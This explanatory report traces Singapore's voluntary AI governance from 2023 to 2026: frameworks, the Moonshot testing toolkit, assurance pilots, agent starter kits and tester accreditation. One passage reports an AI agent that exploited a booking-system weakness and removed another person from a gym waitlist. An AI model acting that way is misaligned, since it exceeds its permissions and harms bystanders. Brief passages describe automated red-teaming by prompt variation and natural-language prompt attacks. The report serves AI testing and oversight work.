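Singapore's government said openly that it had no plans for a general AI law. "We are currently not looking at regulating AI," IMDA's Lee Wan Sie told the US broadcaster CNBC in June 2023 (*Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet*). She said the government would first learn how industry was using AI, and that regulation might follow. On 6 July, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament for the ruling party, asked whether the government would study the creation of an AI regulator. Teo's ministry, MCI, replied that it could not adopt a "one-size-fits-all approach" or anticipate every risk (MCI, 2023).

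IMDA and Aicadium had argued in their paper that a regulator that requires models to be safe must be able to tell whether a particular model is safe, but researchers were still working out how to test generative AI. The regulator would also need more skilled staff. They therefore concluded that governments should invest in tools, standards and their own capacity before legislating. Lee made the same point to CNBC: "if I want to enforce [regulation], I must know how to do it." That November, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong acknowledged that his government, like most, knew no more about AI than the technology industry did (Goh, 2023, *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience*).

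Existing laws might serve in the meantime. In April, the opposition MP He Ting Ru had asked how the government would protect citizens from AI-powered scams such as voice cloning. Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, answered that AI was a group of technologies with different effects in different fields. He said the government would deal with such scams through its work on fraud, cybersecurity and crime, according to the transcript in the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023).

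Early rules also have drawbacks. IMDA and Aicadium warned that strict regulation of open-source models could stifle innovation by making collaboration harder. Chesterman observed that small jurisdictions such as Singapore were wary of driving innovation elsewhere. Mukherji's *As AI regulation looms, should Asia follow West's lead* quotes Amit Joshi, a professor at the business school IMD, who thought Singapore needed basic guardrails against misuse but otherwise favoured a "wait-and-watch approach".

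Teo compared AI safeguards with brakes, speed limits, seatbelts and airbags, which give road users confidence. She added that effective safeguards for AI would "take time and good research to discover". Her comparison supports waiting until engineers have developed a device that works before legislators make it compulsory. It is still consistent with regulation, since most countries require drivers to wear seatbelts and obey speed limits.

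### The case against waiting

Other governments were already writing binding rules. China had drafted regulations for generative AI, and a week after the summit the European Parliament approved its version of the EU's AI Act, which imposed the strictest duties on high-risk uses. The EU's experience supports arguments both for and against regulating early. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the rapid growth of generative AI then made it harder for lawmakers to agree, according to GovInsider's *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?*. The Parliament responded by adding duties for foundation models, so starting early did not stop lawmakers from correcting the draft later.

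Chesterman described the timing problem as the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easy to regulate while its harms are unclear, but much harder to regulate by the time they are clear. Singapore's argument gives much more weight to the drawbacks of acting early than to those of acting late. At the 5 June symposium, Araz Taeihagh of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argued that governments should anticipate problems instead of waiting to respond, because they react slowly and the gap between what companies and regulators know keeps growing. Chesterman was more sympathetic to Singapore's gradual approach and thought that most laws could already cover most uses of AI.

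Some kinds of law can work even when tests are scarce. A ban on unfair chatbots would be hard to enforce without an accepted measure of fairness. A duty to publish the proposed "nutrition label" would be much easier to enforce, because an official can see whether the label exists and which parts are blank. So would a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines, which Firth-Butterfield considered one of the most obvious requirements of transparency. Courts can also decide liability for harm without a benchmark agreed in advance, by judging each case on its facts.

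Existing laws also suit some harms better than others. Puthucheary's answer works for scams, where the police have a criminal to pursue, but is less helpful when nobody intends harm, as with the doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis. A commentary from a Singaporean think tank, RSIS (2021), had already argued that governments would eventually have to address harms that AI causes even when it functions as intended, a category that includes hallucination as Koene described it.

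He Ting Ru had also asked for a timeline for any regulation. Puthucheary promised to keep reviewing the technology and the government's approach, but gave no date. IMDA and Aicadium did not specify how good the tests would have to be, or how much expertise the state would need, before legislation made sense, so outsiders could not judge whether the government was getting closer to regulating. In December 2023 Lee Wan Sie still considered it "premature to impose hard regulations", according to her slides for an international standards committee, published by JTC 1 (2023).

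## How did Singapore's approach to generative AI develop after the summit?

Singapore kept to the order it had set out in June 2023, with guidance and testing tools first and legislation later, if at all. Within a year, IMDA had turned the discussion paper into a national framework, and it later wrote guidance for AI agents and chatbots. The Foundation built a tool that could test language models, which the original toolkit could not do, and in October 2026 it accredited its first outside testing firms. Companies still decide whether to use any of this. Singapore has no general AI law, although its government is now studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

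### From six dimensions to nine

IMDA and the Foundation released a draft of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* for comment in January 2024 and finalised it on 30 May. The framework explicitly links itself to the summit, stating that it "builds on the policy ideas highlighted in our Discussion Paper". IMDA and the Foundation thanked OpenAI, Google, Meta, film and recording industry associations, and Simon Chesterman, among others, for feedback. Chesterman had doubted in 2023 that watermarking would work without binding rules.

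All six dimensions of the discussion paper survived, and IMDA and the Foundation added three.

| Discussion paper, June 2023 | Framework, May 2024 | Main request in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Accountability | Divide duties by how much control each party has, and find ways to compensate users |
| Data use | Data | Clarify how privacy law applies, and discuss copyright with all sides |
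| Model development and deployment | Trusted development and deployment | Adopt common safety practices and disclose them on a "food label" |
| Assurance and evaluation | Testing and assurance | Standardise tests and build up a pool of independent testers |
| Safety and alignment research | Safety and alignment R&D | Speed up research through cooperation between national AI safety institutes |
| The public good | AI for public good | Widen access, retrain workers, improve public services and limit energy use |
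| None | Incident reporting | Report weaknesses and failures |
| None | Security | Defend models against new kinds of attack |
| None | Content provenance | Show where content came from |

Incident reporting has two parts. Before anything goes wrong, developers would let outsiders report weaknesses, then fix and publish them within a set time, typically 90 days for ordinary software. After a failure, an organisation would notify the people who need to know, possibly including the public and the government. IMDA and the Foundation did not define a serious incident, but pointed for reference to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report one within 15 days.

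The framework asks developers to plan for attacks at every stage of building a system. Because a chatbot accepts any sentence, an attacker can put a harmful instruction in ordinary language, which a firewall that blocks known patterns may miss. The framework suggests filtering unsafe prompts and using forensic tools to find malicious code hidden inside a model.

Content provenance means information about the origin of an image, video or recording. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content, while cryptographic provenance is a protected record of a file's origin and edits. IMDA and the Foundation listed weaknesses in both: only the company that adds a watermark can read it, people can strip provenance data from a file, and few consumers understand either technique. They wanted publishers to display provenance information and the industry to agree on which edits need a label. They conceded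 that technical solutions would probably also need "enforcement mechanisms", which is close to what Chesterman had said.

The discussion paper had already proposed watermarks, under accountability, and rewards for finding flaws, under assurance. The bigger change was probably on liability, which the paper had left unresolved. IMDA and the Foundation now suggested that developers could promise to cover certain claims, as some already did for copyright, and that governments could update their laws to make it easier for users to prove harm. For cases these measures did not cover, they raised no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who caused the damage. Any of these would have helped a patient harmed by a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, but they were ideas for further study and created no right to compensation.

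They also went further on extreme risks, which the discussion paper had covered only in a box. They recommended testing models for dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help, and suggested that governments could set risk thresholds above which a model would face extra oversight. Singapore has not announced any such threshold.

### Guidance for agents and chatbots

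Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum meeting in Davos on 22 January 2026. The framework covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for their users, such as making a booking or a payment. It has four parts, according to a summary by the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia (2026). Organisations should limit what an agent can reach, including its tools and data, and name the points at which a person must approve its actions. They should also apply technical controls, such as baseline tests and lists of permitted services, and give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

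The human checkpoints matter most for irreversible actions. When the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked about the checkpoints in parliament, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MCI's successor, replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review (MDDI, 2026).

The agent framework came after the summit but did not clearly draw on it. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* traces the agent framework to the 2020 framework for traditional AI and to guidelines for particular sectors. IMDA updated the agent framework in May 2026 with case studies from companies including PwC, Workday and Tencent. The same month, IMDA published a discussion paper in which a legal working group examined how existing law assigns liability for what agents do, so the question that Firth-Butterfield had raised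 in 2023 was still open.

The chatbot guidelines of 20 July 2026 look more like a product of the 2023 debate. IMDA asked companies that offer chatbots to the public to publish an "info card", a single page or document written in plain language. Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* lists the four questions it should answer:

- What can the chatbot do, and what can it not do?
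- How reliable and safe is it?
- How will the company use and protect the user's data?
- How can the user report a problem?

Each answer needs at least one concrete statement that a user can act on, such as a warning to check the chatbot's answers before making an important decision. "We take safety seriously" would not count. When someone first uses the chatbot, the company should show a short safety statement with a link to the card, and update the card when the chatbot's abilities or risks change significantly.

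Teo compared the card to a medicine label, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). The card clearly resembles the "nutrition label" of 2023, but Rajah & Tann Asia and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026) both describe the guidelines without mentioning the discussion paper. The 2023 label was meant to describe a model, including its training datasets, while the info card describes a finished chatbot to its users. Users can learn from the card whether the company trains models on their conversations, but none of its four questions covers the model's original training data, which every panellist in the 2023 debate on responsibility had wanted developers to disclose.

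Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC and Singapore Airlines were among the organisations that told IMDA they intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the following year, which is a weaker commitment than promising to publish a card.

### Building tests for language models

Work on testing began sooner. On 31 October 2023, IMDA and the Foundation announced the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, where model developers, companies that use their models and outside testers could try out evaluations together. The sandbox came with a draft catalogue of existing tests, which, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, recommended a minimum set for developers to run before releasing a language model.

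The recommended tests covered robustness, factuality, bias, toxic output and data governance. The discussion paper's example metrics had included explainability but not factuality. The change makes sense for a chatbot, because a false answer is more likely to harm users than not knowing which words in the prompt produced it. The catalogue was a first attempt to choose the common metrics that the discussion paper had called for. IMDA and the Foundation cited both documents in the 2024 framework.

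A catalogue lists tests but does not run them. To run them, companies can use Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit the Foundation released in May 2024 for benchmarking and red-teaming language models and the applications built on them.

To run a benchmark, a user selects a model or application in Moonshot and enters an access key to connect to it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. The user then chooses a "recipe", which combines a set of prompts, a template that adds instructions to each prompt, and a metric for scoring the replies. Moonshot sends the prompts, collects the replies and calculates the score. Some metrics compare each reply with a reference answer, and others use a second language model as the judge.

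Moonshot can convert scores into grades from A to E, whereas the original AI Verify toolkit gave no grades. Suppose a bank writes 200 questions about its savings accounts, and its chatbot answers 170 correctly, for a score of 85%. If the recipe sets the cut-off for an A at 80%, the chatbot gets an A. But whoever writes the recipe chooses the cut-off, and 30 wrong answers in 200 may be far too many for a bank.

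A person can do red-teaming by hand, typing a prompt and comparing the replies of several models. In automated red-teaming, an attack module produces variations on a starting prompt, for instance by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols or having another language model rewrite it. Moonshot sends each variation and records the reply. This finds weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, but if an attack fails, other variations may still work.

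Grades from different recipes are not comparable, so the Foundation also looked for a shared benchmark. In May 2024 it agreed to develop one with MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes widely used AI benchmarks. MLCommons released the first full version of its AILuminate benchmark that December. The benchmark grades a chatbot by comparing its responses with reference models' responses to prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and hate.

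In May 2025, AI Verify's written testing framework was extended to generative AI, which Moonshot already covered. A company can now use the framework's process checks for a chatbot and Moonshot for the technical tests. The AI Verify Foundation, launched at the summit in June 2023, built Moonshot, which provides the generative AI tests that its first toolkit lacked.

### What happened when outsiders did the testing

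In February 2025, IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to see how testing worked on products in real use. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the 17 were for internal users, and most kept a person involved, so the results apply less to chatbots that deal with the public unsupervised.

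According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants found it hard even to decide what to test. They seldom used ready-made benchmark datasets, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most wrote questions for their own use case, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual situations. They relied mainly on human reviewers and language models to score the answers. The Foundation concluded that human review alone would not scale, but that people had to calibrate the automated judges carefully. It also advised testers to check the intermediate steps inside an application, which it called necessary for agents.

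These findings suggest that common metrics will be harder to establish. A hospital's test of its own chatbot is more useful to the hospital than a general benchmark, but nobody can use it to compare that chatbot with a bank's. Organisations can still share a testing method, and IMDA began writing one.

The result was a "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025) reports that the government presented a draft at ATxSummit 2025. IMDA issued version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented. The kit covers hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Moonshot's documentation lists only four risks and omits bias, so IMDA apparently added bias later. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing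 LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) credits the pilot as a rich source of insights.

The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. An application had to cover something new to IMDA and the Foundation, such as a different industry or type of risk, and the tester had to understand the difference between testing an application and testing its underlying model (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

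By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group contributed 13, which suggests the total includes the pilot's 17. Changi General Hospital and the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up treatment protocols and doses. Vulcan tested a Thai bank group's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Thirty is a small number for a programme meant to establish norms, but the applications were working products, and the Foundation published the case studies.

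In 2026 Singapore also took its methods abroad by proposing an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* credits the AI Verify toolkit, the starter kit and the sandbox with contributing to the proposal.

### Testing agents, and testing the testers

On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a second starter kit, for AI agents. He cited recent cases of agents behaving in ways nobody intended. In one case in Australia, an agent assigned to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

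That case shows why a test of the final answer is not enough. If the user gets a place in the class, the agent looks successful, and only a record of its actions reveals what it did to the other customer. The kit has four steps, listed in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), and a company testing a similar agent might apply them like this:

1. Identify the risks. The agent might change other people's bookings.
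2. Design the tests. The company sets up a copy of the booking system with a full class and asks the agent for a place.
3. Analyse the results and logs. Testers check which tools the agent used, what data it read and whether it stayed within its permissions.
4. Monitor and retest. The company keeps watching the agent in use and repeats the tests.

IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Chee traces the kit to the agent framework and the first starter kit, both from January 2026, so its connection to the 2023 summit is indirect.

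Ng also named the first five firms in the Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Teo had announced in May: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The Foundation explained in EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that businesses had trouble finding qualified AI testing firms because they had no clear definition of one. The discussion paper had already called for independent testers, the 2024 framework had suggested accrediting them eventually, and participants in the 2025 pilot had asked for an accreditation scheme.

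The Foundation assesses a firm's technical skill against guidelines such as the first starter kit, and considers its track record, finances and capacity. Firms must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free, lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, so a firm that is good at attacking chatbots does not automatically qualify for other kinds.

In 2023, a company assessed itself by running the toolkit on its own model with its own data, and nobody verified its checklist answers. Now a company can hire an outside tester whose competence the Foundation has examined.

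The AI Verify Foundation accredits testers rather than products, and its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe. An assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time, so if a company changes its chatbot the next day, the report describes the old version. The buyer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

### Still no general AI law

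Singapore has no legislation that specifically governs the use of AI, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. But Parliament has passed at least one narrower binding law, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, to stop people from misusing digitally generated or manipulated content that depicts candidates during elections.

General laws also apply to AI. In a written reply of 7 July 2026, MDDI (2026) gave two examples: the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams, and employers that use AI in hiring will have to comply with the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act. MDDI (2025) had cited the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act in an earlier reply. Unlike the frameworks and starter kits described here, which are voluntary, these acts are legally binding.

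Members of parliament have repeatedly asked when voluntary guidance will become compulsory. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) first noted that testing standards were "still developing", much the same reason officials had given in 2023. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for agents in high-risk sectors, and the ministry named no trigger. The July reply listed three general considerations: how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. When Cai asked about mandatory requirements again in August, MDDI (2026) referred him to that reply.

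The government's tone changed in the autumn. On 17 September, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, Teo raised the possibility of AI safety regulation in a LinkedIn post, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). On 6 October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tighter protection as systems became more autonomous. The starter kit for agents, released eight days later, was also voluntary guidance.
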